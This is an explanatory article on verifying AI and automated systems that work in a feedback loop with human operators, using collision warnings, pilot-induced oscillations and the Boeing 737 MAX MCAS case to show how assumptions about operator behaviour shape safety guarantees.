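# Verifying AI Systems That Operate in a Closed Loop with People

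## How a person in the loop changes what must be verified

In engineering, verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement. When an AI system advises or assists a person, the requirement usually concerns a result they produce together, such as a drive without a collision. The person, who might be a pilot, a driver or a chatbot user, is called the *operator*. The operator's actions depend on the AI's latest output, and the AI's next output depends on those actions. Checking either one alone therefore leaves part of the requirement unchecked. The tools for checking them together come mostly from control theory, the branch of engineering mathematics that deals with systems whose outputs return to them as inputs.

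### A warning and a driver

Forward collision warning is a simple case. Sensors in a car measure the gap to the vehicle ahead, software estimates whether a crash is coming, and a sound and a light alert the driver, who may then brake. The *world* is the road and the two vehicles, the *AI* is the warning software, and the *operator* is the driver. The software's *observations* are the gap and closing speed, and the driver's are the road and the alert. Their *actions* also differ, since the software issues warnings and the driver presses the brake pedal.

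The US federal rule on these systems, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires both the warning and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes itself when a collision is imminent. Automakers already fit automatic braking to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds sold in the country, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The rule's stricter performance tests become mandatory in September 2029, but the road safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed in November 2026 to move that date to 2031, according to its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

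The rule specifies what the driver does in each test run. In some runs, the car approaches a stopped vehicle at 70 to 100 km/h, and the driver presses the brake pedal 1.0 ± 0.1 seconds after the warning, far enough to slow the car at 0.4 g. In other runs, at 10 to 80 km/h, the driver doesn't brake. The car must not hit the vehicle ahead in either case. This is a sensible way to compare cars because every car is tested with the same driver behavior, but the specified driver never hesitates for two seconds and has never learned to ignore the alert.

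### The vocabulary of control

The *state* of a system is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determines how the system evolves. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the set should also be minimal, with no redundant variables. For the two vehicles, position and speed make up much of the state. For the driver, the state has to include variables that nobody can measure directly, such as attention and trust in the alert.

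*Feedback* means that a system's output influences its input. A control textbook from Pearson classifies controllers by the information they use. An *open-loop* controller ignores the output it controls, while a *closed-loop* controller measures that output and uses it in its computation. A toaster on a timer is open-loop and a thermostat is closed-loop. Similarly, *open-loop evaluation* of an AI scores it on recorded inputs that its outputs cannot change. *Closed-loop evaluation* scores it while its outputs affect what it encounters next, including what people do.

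Two properties matter most once a loop is closed. A loop is *stable* if disturbances die out: the car ahead slows briefly, the driver behind brakes and recovers, and the gap settles again. A set of states is *invariant* if the system, once inside, never leaves. The Stanford lecture *Invariant sets, conservation, and dissipation* puts this as a condition on every trajectory $x$ and every time $t$:

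$$x(t) \in C \;\Rightarrow\; x(\tau) \in C \quad \text{for all } \tau \ge t.$$

Stability does not imply invariance, nor does invariance imply stability. A stable loop can pass through a collision before it settles, and a loop that never stops oscillating can still keep a safe gap throughout. Safety arguments usually need invariance of some set that contains no failures.

The word "stability" causes confusion between fields. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that recent machine-learning work uses it for a model whose performance survives a shift in the data, whereas control engineers use it for the behaviour of a dynamic system over time. A classifier can therefore keep performing well when the data shift and still drive an unstable loop.

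### Proof, testing and run-time assurance

*Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation (NSF) workshop, compares the three broad ways engineers can support a claim of safety. Formal verification proves that a property holds in a mathematical model of the system, even in the worst case the model allows, but it scales badly and requires assumptions about the environment. Testing and simulation can handle far larger systems but guarantee nothing about untested cases. Statistical methods can estimate a probability from samples, but this requires assumptions about where the samples came from. Run-time assurance monitors the deployed system and may intervene, though a monitor often lacks the ground truth needed to detect that something has gone wrong.

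A person in the loop complicates each of these methods. The report's example of a formal result uses the ACAS Xu benchmark, a family of neural networks that help unmanned aircraft avoid mid-air collisions. A verifier can prove that certain inputs to such a network always lead to certain outputs. If a human pilot had to carry out the network's advice, that proof would not show whether the pilot did so. A proof about the whole loop would need a *human response model*, which is a rule or learned model of what the operator may do. A test would need real people or a stand-in for them. A run-time monitor, at least, runs with the actual operator in the loop. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) makes a related case for acting at run time, arguing that safety requirements depend on the user, the task and the surroundings, and that no training procedure can list all of these beforehand.

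### Three coupled equations

Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, write the whole loop as three update rules. Let $s_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, $z^{H}_t$ the operator's internal state (beliefs and intentions) and $z^{AI}_t$ the AI's internal state. Write $a$ for actions and $o$ for observations. Then

$$s_{t+1} = f^{s}(s_t,\, a^{AI}_t,\, a^{H}_t)$$

$$z^{H}_{t+1} = f^{H}(z^{H}_t,\, a^{AI}_t,\, a^{H}_t,\, o^{H}_t)$$

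$$z^{AI}_{t+1} = f^{AI}(z^{AI}_t,\, a^{AI}_t,\, a^{H}_t,\, o^{AI}_t)$$

Each party chooses its action from its own internal state, through a policy: $a^{H}_t = \pi^{H}(z^{H}_t)$ and $a^{AI}_t = \pi^{AI}(z^{AI}_t)$.

In the car, the sensors deliver $o^{AI}$, the software updates $z^{AI}$, and its policy issues a warning, $a^{AI}$. The warning enters the second equation and changes the driver's internal state, $z^{H}$, and the driver looks up. The new $z^{H}$ leads to a press on the brake, $a^{H}$, which enters the first equation and slows the car. The sensors then measure a different gap. Even if there was no danger, the warning has changed $z^{H}$, and that change carries over to the next warning.

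The AI has direct access only to $z^{AI}$. It receives partial evidence about $s$ through its sensors or other inputs and can register some of what the operator does, but it has no access to $z^{H}$ or to the policy $\pi^{H}$. In Bajcsy and Fisac's account, $z^{AI}$ therefore represents all the world states and operator states that fit what the AI has received so far. For a chatbot, it is a *latent state*, the model's learned internal summary of the conversation. A guarantee stated in terms of $z^{AI}$ covers only the failures that the AI can recognise. A car can detect that it has hit something, but a chatbot may receive no sign that it has distressed a user.

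Amo Alonso and Pavone do not give the operator a separate equation. They describe a generative model as four nested dynamical processes, the outermost being its exchanges with the outside world, and in their flight-booking example they treat the user's reply as the world's response. This is simpler and may be enough for steering the model, but for verifying the model and operator together, it hides the variable most likely to cause trouble. The third equation may also need to be extended. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers AI systems with authority to change their own parameters, tools or objectives during operation, in which case $f^{AI}$ and $\pi^{AI}$ do not stay fixed either.

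### Why separate checks do not add up

Suppose a car travels at 100 km/h towards a stopped vehicle, and the driver brakes at 0.4 g, as in the federal test. Leave automatic braking aside. Stopping takes 98 m from the moment the brakes bite. If the driver needs $r$ seconds to react, the warning must come at a time to collision $T$ (the gap divided by the closing speed) of at least

$$T \ge r + \frac{v}{2a} \approx r + 3.5 \text{ seconds}.$$

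Suppose one team verifies that the software always warns the driver 4.6 seconds ahead, and another verifies that drivers react within 1.0 second. Together, the two results imply that the car stops with less than 2 m to spare. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car hits the obstacle at about 35 km/h.

Warning drivers earlier may not fix this, because it leaves more time for the danger to disappear by itself. More warnings then turn out false, and false warnings can make drivers slower to react. The reaction time now depends on the warning policy, and the requirement becomes $T \ge r(T) + 3.5$. In the extreme case, where each extra second of warning adds a second to the reaction time, warning earlier never helps. A more ordinary problem is that the second team measured $r$ under one warning policy and the manufacturer then shipped another.

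Experimental evidence suggests that a system's past outputs affect how people respond to later ones. In *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* (Weibull, Norell and colleagues, 2026), 80 drivers in a simulator were alerted to an emergency vehicle approaching from behind. Drivers whose first alert was true delayed the vehicle by 1.58 seconds on average, while those who had first received a false alert delayed it by 8.45 seconds when a true one came. By the final alert, when both groups had received one true and one false alert, the order no longer made a significant difference.

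Collision warnings may work differently, and the evidence on false alarms is mixed, so a designer cannot simply assume a value for $r$. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which false alarms lowered compliance and others in which compliance hardly changed. Even a correct warning does not always speed up the response. *Comparison of Experienced and Novice Drivers’ Visual and Driving Behaviors* reports that drivers in simulated near-collisions took longer to brake with a warning than without one, perhaps because they were not distracted to begin with.

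Assumptions about how the operator behaves matter more when the AI's effect depends on the operator's response. *Counterfactual simulations applied to SHRP2 crashes* (2017) simulated how 34 rear-end crashes recorded in ordinary driving would have unfolded if the cars had carried a safety system. For collision warning, the share of crashes avoided differed greatly between conceptually different models of the driver. The choice of model made little difference for automatic braking, which does not wait for the driver. However, Bärgman, Svärd and colleagues (2023) observe that simulation is not yet common for systems that affect driver behaviour, such as monitors that warn a driver who looks away from the road for too long.

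Recorded data are an unreliable test of a new AI because the first two equations depend on $a^{AI}$, so changing the AI can change how the operator and the world behave. Recordings made under the old AI contain situations that the new system will never produce and lack others that it will. Even where the outward situation matches, the operator's internal state may not. For example, a driver with a different history of warnings may act differently in front of the same obstacle. Open-loop and closed-loop scores can diverge for both reasons, and collecting more recordings under the old AI does not fix either.

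### Stating the conditions

Any guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which safety engineers write down as an *operational design domain*. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) defines this as the set of conditions under which an AI-based system is meant to function safely, and notes that experts traditionally write it by hand. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) describes the standards body ASAM's format for road vehicles, which has three top-level categories: scenery (such as road types), environment (such as weather), and dynamic objects (such as other vehicles and pedestrians). A designer can choose whether anything left unmentioned counts as included or excluded.

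None of the three categories is specifically for the driver of the equipped car. Similarly, the federal braking rule does not include the driver in its test conditions, which cover temperature (0 to 40 °C), dry pavement and the absence of rain or fog. It puts the driver's one-second reaction in the test procedure, although the result depends on that reaction just as much.

Bajcsy and Fisac use the term "operational design domain" more broadly, to include assumptions about behaviour. In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, the domain limits the thrust and angle of attack that each aircraft can apply. The counterpart for a person is an *action bound*, the set of operator actions that the analysis treats as possible in a given state. General-purpose AI mostly lacks a stated domain of this kind. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) finds that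 most algorithmic assessments audit a system's general properties without considering where it will operate, and proposes operational design domains for these systems too. For a chatbot, that would mean stating who will use it and what they may do with its answers.

### The case for analysing the loop

Bajcsy and Fisac argue that AI safety should be treated as a feedback loop, in which the AI's present decisions and the human responses to them shape later safety. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. The chatbot suggests putting a bowl in the microwave, and the child picks a metal one. A filter for harmful text would not catch this advice, because the harm comes from what the child does next. A chatbot that took account of the child's next step would have specified a microwave-safe bowl.

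In their view, control theory and generative AI each lack what the other has. Control theory can certify interactive systems, but it has relied on hand-built descriptions of the world and rigid models of people that ignore context. Without good models, engineers assume the worst of everyone, which makes the automation overcautious even in normal use. Generative AI has flexible representations and increasingly good models of human behaviour, but no mature method for analysing the loop between a system and its users. It can often detect an unsafe input, but it has no systematic way to link that detection to a response that looks several steps ahead. They therefore propose computing the set of latent states from which the AI can still avoid failure, even under the worst operator behaviour within the action bound, and using a run-time filter to keep the system in that set.

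The diagnosis is better established than the remedy. Bajcsy and Fisac themselves expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare catastrophes. Control ideas have since spread among people who study language models. *When control meets large language models* (2026) surveys work that treats the models as state-space systems to study how far an outside controller can observe and steer them. That work helps with the third equation, but the second, which describes the operator, is still the hard one.

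*Science of Safe AI*, the report of the NSF workshop that both Bajcsy and Fisac attended, leaves much of this open. It starts from the premise that users will make errors, game systems and use them in unintended ways, and that the AI should cause no harm regardless. Taken literally, this is the widest possible action bound, and few useful systems could meet it. For example, no warning can stop a driver who accelerates into the car ahead. Current practice relies on safe defaults and fail-safe modes, but the report leaves open how systems can degrade gracefully when something fails, how to define and measure safety where trust, autonomy and mutual adaptation are involved, and how to reason about several safety goals that conflict or have no common scale. These questions come before any choice of method, because proofs and tests both need a stated property. Participants also worried that a system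 that overestimates the worst case can become so cautious that it is less safe.

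## Instability when operator and machine correct each other

When two parties both try to correct an error, they can make it grow, even if each works properly. Aviation has a long record of such cases, called *pilot-induced oscillations*, in which an aircraft swings up and down or from side to side because of the pilot's attempts to steady it. The US military's definition, which Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings* reproduces, covers oscillations that persist or become uncontrollable because of those attempts. The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) objects to the word "induced" because it implies that the pilot is at fault. It attributes most severe cases to flaws in the aircraft's design, especially in its flight control system, that mislead the pilot into making the oscillation worse.

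Many of these oscillations are harmless. Tests of the SAAB J-35 fighter in 1960 produced 15 incidents, 7 of them on a pilot's first flight in the aircraft. The National Research Council treats such incidents as part of learning. A pilot who doesn't yet have the feel of the aircraft briefly overcorrects, then lets go of the stick, and the aircraft settles by itself. The problem disappears with practice.

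A T-38 trainer flight in the same year was much more dangerous. The aircraft's automatic pitch damping had started a small oscillation on its own, so the pilot switched the damping off and tried to steady the aircraft with the stick. Within about one cycle, the aircraft was swinging between about +5 and −5 g. The swings then grew to 8 g, close to the design limits, and ended when the pilot stopped trying to control them.

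### The crossover model

The standard explanation starts with a simple task. A pilot sees an error, such as the difference between the desired and actual pitch angle, and moves the stick to reduce it. Engineers describe the pilot and the aircraft by *transfer functions*, which give the change in size and timing of a sine wave as it passes through each of them. McRuer and Krendel (1974), in *Mathematical Models of Human Pilot Behavior*, write $Y_p$ for the pilot and $Y_c$ for the aircraft. Their *crossover model* states that the product of the two has nearly the same form for almost any aircraft a person can fly:

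$$Y_p(s)\,Y_c(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s}.$$

Dividing by $s$ means integrating over time. For a sine wave of frequency $\omega$, $s$ equals $j\omega$, where $j$ is the square root of −1. The factor $e^{-\tau s}$ is a delay of $\tau$ seconds, which includes the pilot's perception, thinking and muscle response and any small lags in the aircraft. The *crossover frequency* $\omega_c$, in radians per second, is the frequency at which a sine wave goes once around the loop without growing or shrinking. The approximation holds near this frequency, and the loop's behavior there determines whether it is stable.

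The model is easier to picture as an equation in time. If $m$ is the pitch angle and $e$ is the error, then

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = \omega_c\, e(t-\tau).$$

The aircraft moves towards the target at a rate proportional to the error $\tau$ seconds ago. With $\omega_c = 4$, an error of one degree produces a correction of four degrees per second, $\tau$ seconds later. A pilot who corrects more strongly has a higher *gain*, which raises $\omega_c$.

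For the product to keep this form, the pilot has to behave differently with each type of aircraft. McRuer and Krendel illustrate this with recordings of people tracking a moving target, most of them from one highly trained subject. The three simplest cases are:

| What the stick controls | $Y_c$ | What the pilot does | $Y_p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | $K$ | Builds up the correction for as long as the error lasts | $K_p e^{-\tau s}/s$ |
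| Rate of movement | $K/s$ | Corrects in proportion to the error | $K_p e^{-\tau s}$ |
| Acceleration | $K/s^2$ | Responds to how fast the error is changing | $K_p s\, e^{-\tau s}$ |

Multiplying $Y_p$ by $Y_c$ gives the same expression in every row, with $\omega_c = K_pK$.

Pilots adapt in this way because they need to keep the loop stable and the error small. The integrator $1/s$ helps with both. It makes the loop respond strongly to slow changes, so the aircraft follows them closely, and weakly to fast changes, for which the pilot's correction would come too late. It also delays a sine wave by only a quarter of a cycle, which leaves some room for the pilot's reaction time. When the stick controls acceleration, the pilot has to anticipate how the error will change, which is harder. McRuer and Krendel found that this lengthened the effective delay.

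### How much delay the loop can tolerate

A correction normally opposes the error, but if it arrives half a cycle late, the error has changed sign and the correction adds to it. An oscillation can therefore sustain itself if the loop delays a sine wave by half a cycle ($\pi$ radians) without changing its amplitude.

In the crossover model, the size of the returning wave is $\omega_c/\omega$ times the original, which equals 1 at $\omega = \omega_c$. At that frequency, the integrator contributes a lag of $\pi/2$ and the delay contributes $\omega_c\tau$. The *phase margin* is the further lag that the loop could take before it reached $\pi$:

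$$\phi_m = \pi - \left(\frac{\pi}{2} + \omega_c\tau\right) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \omega_c\tau.$$

The loop is stable as long as $\omega_c\tau < \pi/2$, or about 1.57.

Suppose a pilot works at $\omega_c = 4$ rad/s with a total delay of $\tau = 0.25$ s. Then $\omega_c\tau = 1$, and the margin is 0.57 radians, or about 33 degrees. At this $\omega_c$, the delay can grow by only about 0.14 s before the loop becomes unstable. A new flight computer that adds 0.15 s of processing time raises the total delay to 0.40 s and $\omega_c\tau$ to 1.6, so the loop is unstable even though the pilot's skill and the accuracy of the computer's commands haven't changed.

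Because this loop is barely past the limit, the oscillation would grow slowly at first, repeating about every 1.6 seconds and doubling in amplitude roughly every 20 seconds. The pilot could restore the original margin by correcting less strongly, at $\omega_c = 2.5$, but the aircraft would then follow the target more slowly, which may not be acceptable just above a runway.

The delays in this example are realistic. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Manual Control II* gives 100 to 250 milliseconds as typical for the human's delay alone. The National Research Council describes a helicopter test in which the pilot had to hover beside a moving target. There was no tendency to oscillate when the helicopter's delay was 90 milliseconds. Adding 100 milliseconds produced a clear tendency to oscillate, and the pilot's rating worsened from 5 to 7 on a scale where 1 is excellent and 10 means that control will be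 lost. The delay may not have been the only cause, since the helicopter's motion can also shake the pilot's arm and move the stick.

In another comparison, test pilots rated two aircraft configurations that were almost identical except for their lag at high frequencies. One received ratings of 2, 2 and 3, and the other 8, 10 and 8. According to the National Research Council, excessive lag is the most important single factor in these essentially linear oscillations.

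Designers can therefore make a loop safer by reducing either the gain or the delay. After a C-17 transport rolled from side to side on approach in 1993, engineers reduced the gain by making the ailerons respond less to the same stick movement, and reduced the delay by removing unnecessary filters.

### What the linear model misses

The crossover model assumes that the behavior of the pilot and the aircraft doesn't change over time, and that doubling an input doubles the response. In many severe oscillations, one of these assumptions fails. Test pilots describe the result as a cliff, because an aircraft can be easy to control one moment and uncontrollable the next.

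The most common cause is a *rate limit*. The actuator that moves a control surface has a maximum speed, which doesn't matter while the pilot's inputs are small. If the pilot moves the stick further at the same tempo, the actuator can't keep up and may still be moving one way after the stick has reversed. The effect is like a sudden extra delay. In a worked example by the National Research Council, a pilot flies an excellent aircraft with a phase margin of 25 degrees. Stick movements 10 to 20 percent larger can use up the whole margin, which has the same effect as adding 0.12 s of delay to the loop.

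At a public display in Stockholm, the pilot of a JAS 39 fighter rolled sharply to level the wings and drove the control surfaces to their limits. The effective delay between the stick and the aircraft's pitch response rose from under 100 milliseconds to around 800, and the pilot ejected within seconds. In such *fly-by-wire* aircraft, the stick controls the surfaces through a computer, so the pilot may feel nothing when an actuator reaches its limit.

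Some fly-by-wire designs also change the gain on purpose, so that the aircraft responds gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more steeply to large ones. Suppose the steep part has three times the slope of the gentle part. When the stick moves one third farther than the point where the slope changes, the command is 1.5 times what the gentle slope would have given. In demanding tasks, pilots typically work at a gain where an increase of about 50 percent, such as this one, makes the loop unstable.

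A pilot's behaviour can also change abruptly. The US Navy's F-14 had a backup control mode in which its tail surfaces could move at only 10 degrees per second instead of 35. To test whether the aircraft could refuel in flight in this mode, a team approached the tanker in small steps. The handling was excellent until about five feet from the refuelling basket. On contact, the aircraft pitched up so violently that it ended above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. Recordings from a second, similar event showed that the pilot's stick inputs had tripled in the last seconds. The pilot had been using the tanker's fuselage as a reference but had then begun to aim at the basket, which required precision of inches rather than feet. The gradual approach gave no warning because the pilot's behaviour changed only at the last step.

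A *mode switch* changes the aircraft's side of the loop. In April 1992, a YF-22 test aircraft made a low pass over a runway in California and began to climb away. When the pilot raised the landing gear, the control software automatically changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick. The response was much too strong for low, slow flight because the thrust-vectoring nozzles were still active. Test rules required the crew to turn them off at low altitude, but the team had not done so. The aircraft oscillated four or five times at a height of about 40 feet and hit the runway. The pilot survived. Investigators found no malfunction, and pilots couldn't reproduce the accident in ground simulators.

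Handing control from automation to a person is also a mode switch. The incidents the National Research Council examined suggest that oscillation is more likely when a pilot suddenly has to take over from an autopilot, particularly if the autopilot has been masking a change in how the aircraft flies. The pilot may keep using a control strategy that suited the aircraft before the change.

### Predicting which aircraft will oscillate

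The National Research Council reviewed five prominent criteria for predicting, before an aircraft flies, whether it is prone to dangerous linear oscillations. It asked whether each criterion was valid, could separate good designs from bad ones, and was easy to apply. None met all three requirements. There were no general criteria for oscillations that depend on rate limits or mode switches.

The Smith-Geddes criterion shows how hard these oscillations are to predict. It estimates the crossover frequency at which a pilot would work, then checks whether the aircraft alone already has a lag of 180 degrees at that frequency. In one set of 51 cases, it predicted that 48 would be prone to oscillation, but only 17 oscillated. A designer who relied on it would have redesigned many acceptable aircraft. It also failed to flag several aircraft that had oscillated in flight, including the X-15, the T-38,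 the YF-12 and a B-2 during refuelling. Some of these were nonlinear cases, which the criterion does not cover, but a designer can't always know in advance whether an oscillation will be nonlinear.

Another criterion uses *phase delay*, a measure of how quickly the aircraft's lag grows as the pilot works faster. For landing, an aircraft counts as susceptible if its phase delay exceeds 0.15 s. The criterion works well on the research flights it was largely based on, but it again rates several of the nonlinear cases as safe.

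In *Unified Theory for Aircraft Handling Qualities and Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, Hess (1997) used a more detailed model of the pilot. It includes the arm muscles and an inner feedback loop, in which the pilot senses the position of the limb holding the stick. Hess applied the model to 32 aircraft configurations that test pilots had flown and rated in aircraft with adjustable dynamics. The strength of the signal in the inner loop tracked the pilots' ratings. Using boundaries on this signal, Hess sorted the configurations into three levels of handling quality and three levels of susceptibility to oscillation, with one error in each classification.

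This result is better than Smith-Geddes achieved, but Hess drew the boundaries using the same 32 configurations. It therefore shows how well the theory fits known cases, not how often it would be right about a new aircraft. The analysis also leaves out rate limits and stick sensitivity, and Hess warns that clearing an aircraft on this basis may be premature.

Hess also proposed that after a sudden disturbance, an experienced pilot may temporarily go back to behaving like a beginner, reacting to how fast the error is changing without using the inner loop. For one configuration, this theory gave an oscillation of 3.26 rad/s, and the frequency in flight was 3.3 rad/s. Hess thought such close agreement was probably luck. For another configuration, the theory gave 3.1 rad/s, but the frequency in flight was 2.2 rad/s.

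A quarter of a century later, Bachelder and Aponso (2022) state in *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling* that there is still no reliable quantitative method for predicting whether a pilot and an aircraft will couple in this way. One reason they give is that nobody can establish beforehand the exact frequency at which a pilot will work, or how the pilot will compensate for the aircraft's lags. They propose a new measure, which gave results consistent with pilots' ratings in an existing data set. However, they developed it from simulator runs with a single pilot, so it needs much wider testing.

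### Why a pilot model cannot be reused

Rearranging the crossover model shows why prediction is so hard:

$$Y_p(s) \approx \frac{\omega_c\, e^{-\tau s}}{s\,Y_c(s)}.$$

The formula for the pilot's response includes the aircraft's dynamics. McRuer and Krendel point out that changing $Y_c$ changes $Y_p$, and can also change $\omega_c$ and $\tau$. An engineer who measures a pilot's response is therefore measuring how that pilot flies one particular aircraft.

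Suppose the engineer measures a pilot whose stick controls the rate of movement and finds $Y_p = K_p e^{-\tau s}$. A redesign then makes the stick control acceleration, so $Y_c = K/s^2$. With the old pilot model, the loop has a lag of $\pi + \omega\tau$ at every frequency, so the calculation shows instability however gently the pilot corrects. But a trained pilot can fly this aircraft by learning to anticipate, so an engineer who relied on the old model would reject a design that people can control.

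Assuming that the pilot has already adapted can be a worse mistake. Right after an unexpected mode switch, the pilot may still respond as if nothing had changed, so the old $Y_p$ acts on the new $Y_c$. A safety analysis therefore has to cover the pilot's old habits with the new machine, the response that develops with practice, and the time in between, when both models may be inaccurate.

The collision warning discussed earlier has the same problem. If a software update changes the timing of the warnings, engineers need new recordings to estimate drivers' reaction times.

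The crossover model assumes that pilots give their full attention to a narrow, continuous tracking task. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes describe human modelling outside such tasks as notoriously problematic. A chatbot user also adapts to the machine, and the two may amplify each other's beliefs, but the crossover model has no formula for that kind of adaptation.

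## Assumptions about how the operator will respond

Engineers who verify a system with a person in it must assume how that person will act, and their result holds only if the assumption is correct. The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the assumption is wrong. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737. In some conditions they pushed the nose up when the aircraft was already at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabilizer on the tail to bring the nose down. A high reading from either of two sensors could trigger MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading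 stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had assessed the danger of MCAS activating by mistake. Boeing had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could override it with the normal controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It had also assumed that they would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the control column and would follow memorised emergency procedures. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, allowed these assumptions, and Boeing used them for all its models.

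On this basis, Boeing classified the hazard as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The category determined how strict the requirements were for equipment, procedures and training.

Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would have done. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. But Boeing didn't simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the pilots received none of the alerts that such a fault also produces.

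On the Lion Air flight that crashed in 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and the two sides of the cockpit showed different airspeeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partially the last few times.

Another crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on its previous flight. After several nose-down movements, they noticed the pattern, and the captain disconnected the electric trim with two cutout switches. They trimmed the aircraft by hand for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian Airlines crew in 2019 apparently used the cutout switches too, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 30 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered electric trim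 inputs, which suggests that the switches were on again. MCAS then made its last nose-down movement.

The three crews each responded differently, and the NTSB found that none of their responses matched Boeing's assumptions. Part of the reason may be the way the pilots and the system acted on each other. Boeing expected pilots to recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabilizer, for which they had a procedure, but the movement these crews met was intermittent. It lasted about ten seconds, then started again about five seconds after the pilots trimmed the nose back up.

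### What the FAA has changed

The FAA's first response also relied on pilots. In November 2018, after the Lion Air crash and four months before the Ethiopian Airlines crash, it ordered a change to the flight manual. The change included a description of the effects of a faulty sensor and an instruction to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight.

In September 2019, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It made seven recommendations to the FAA, including one to require that Boeing consider every alert that could accompany a failure and reduce the harm if pilots responded differently than expected. Another extended this requirement to other manufacturers of large airliners. The NTSB also asked the FAA to develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots, and to set standards for systems that show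 pilots which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already reported in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design.

Change has been slow. After a committee wanted a review of how safety assessments treat human performance, the FAA promised to evaluate its existing rules, policy and industry standards on the human-machine interface (FAA, 2022). A report by the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA, 2023) contains 15 recommendations from an industry working group, on topics including assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative test pilots.

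The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) is a binding rule that standardises how manufacturers assess the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls. It took effect in September 2024 and addressed four long-standing NTSB recommendations from three accident investigations, according to Aviation Daily's *New FAA Safety Rules Address Long-Standing NTSB Concerns*. The revised guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, has sections on justifying assumptions and on flight crew action. But manufacturers still need a sound way to test an assumption about pilots before they can justify it, and the NTSB had asked the FAA to develop one.

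A design can also meet the rules and still be unsafe. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, notes that both Boeing and the FAA suggested the certification had complied with FAA regulations. The staff took this as evidence that the regulations were flawed.

### From every possible action to a prediction

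In control terms, Boeing had used a very narrow action bound. Bajcsy and Fisac write the bound as a function of the AI's internal state:

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z^{AI}) \subseteq \mathcal{A}^{H}.$$

Here $\mathcal{A}^{H}$ contains every action the operator could take, and $\hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z^{AI})$ contains the actions the analysis allows for in the current situation. If the operator takes one action outside the bound, the guarantee no longer applies.

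The widest bound includes every physically possible action. For a pedestrian who walks at 0.6 metres per second and can turn instantly, it includes every direction. After three seconds, the pedestrian could be anywhere within 1.8 metres, and after six seconds anywhere within 3.6 metres, a region with four times the area. A robot that has to avoid the whole region soon has no path left.

Engineers can set limits by hand to narrow the bound. Some limits are physical, such as an aircraft's maximum thrust, and engineers can check them by measurement. Others are norms. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest that a bound might exclude harmful actions that a person takes while aware of the consequences. Such a limit settles who is responsible for an accident, but it doesn't make the action less likely. Boeing assumed that crews "shall" follow their memorised procedures, which is a reasonable instruction to pilots,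 but Boeing used it to predict what they would do.

A third option is to estimate the limits from recorded behaviour. This works well for common actions and badly for rare ones. One example is the time drivers need to take over from an automated car. In *conditionally automated driving*, the car drives itself but may ask the driver to take control. The action bound must therefore allow for the driver doing nothing for a while after the request, and the designer must decide how long.

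Suppose the median takeover time is 3 seconds and the times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. If about two thirds of drivers take between 1.8 and 4.9 seconds, then 0.8 percent need more than 10 seconds. If the same share take between 1.5 and 6.0 seconds, 4.3 percent do. The middle of the distribution looks similar in both cases, but a car that allows 10 seconds would fail five times as often in the second. A study of 30 drivers from the second group would still have a 27 percent chance of recording nobody slower than 10 seconds. These numbers are only an illustration, but in general the bound depends on the slowest drivers, who are the hardest to observe.

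Finally, a learned model can predict what a person will do in a given context. A driver waiting at a stop line, for example, is likely to use the pedals differently from one already crossing it. Such a model usually gives a probability for each action, and excluding actions below a cut-off probability gives a bound on what the person will do. For chatbots, Bajcsy and Fisac suggest prompting a language model to produce a variety of possible user replies. A bound built this way would omit any reply the model never generates, and the replies it does generate may be unrealistic.

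### The noisily rational model

A common way to assign these probabilities is the *noisily rational* model, also called the Boltzmann model. It assumes that people usually choose the action that serves their goals best, but sometimes choose a worse one, and that bad choices are rarer the worse they are:

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(a')}}.$$

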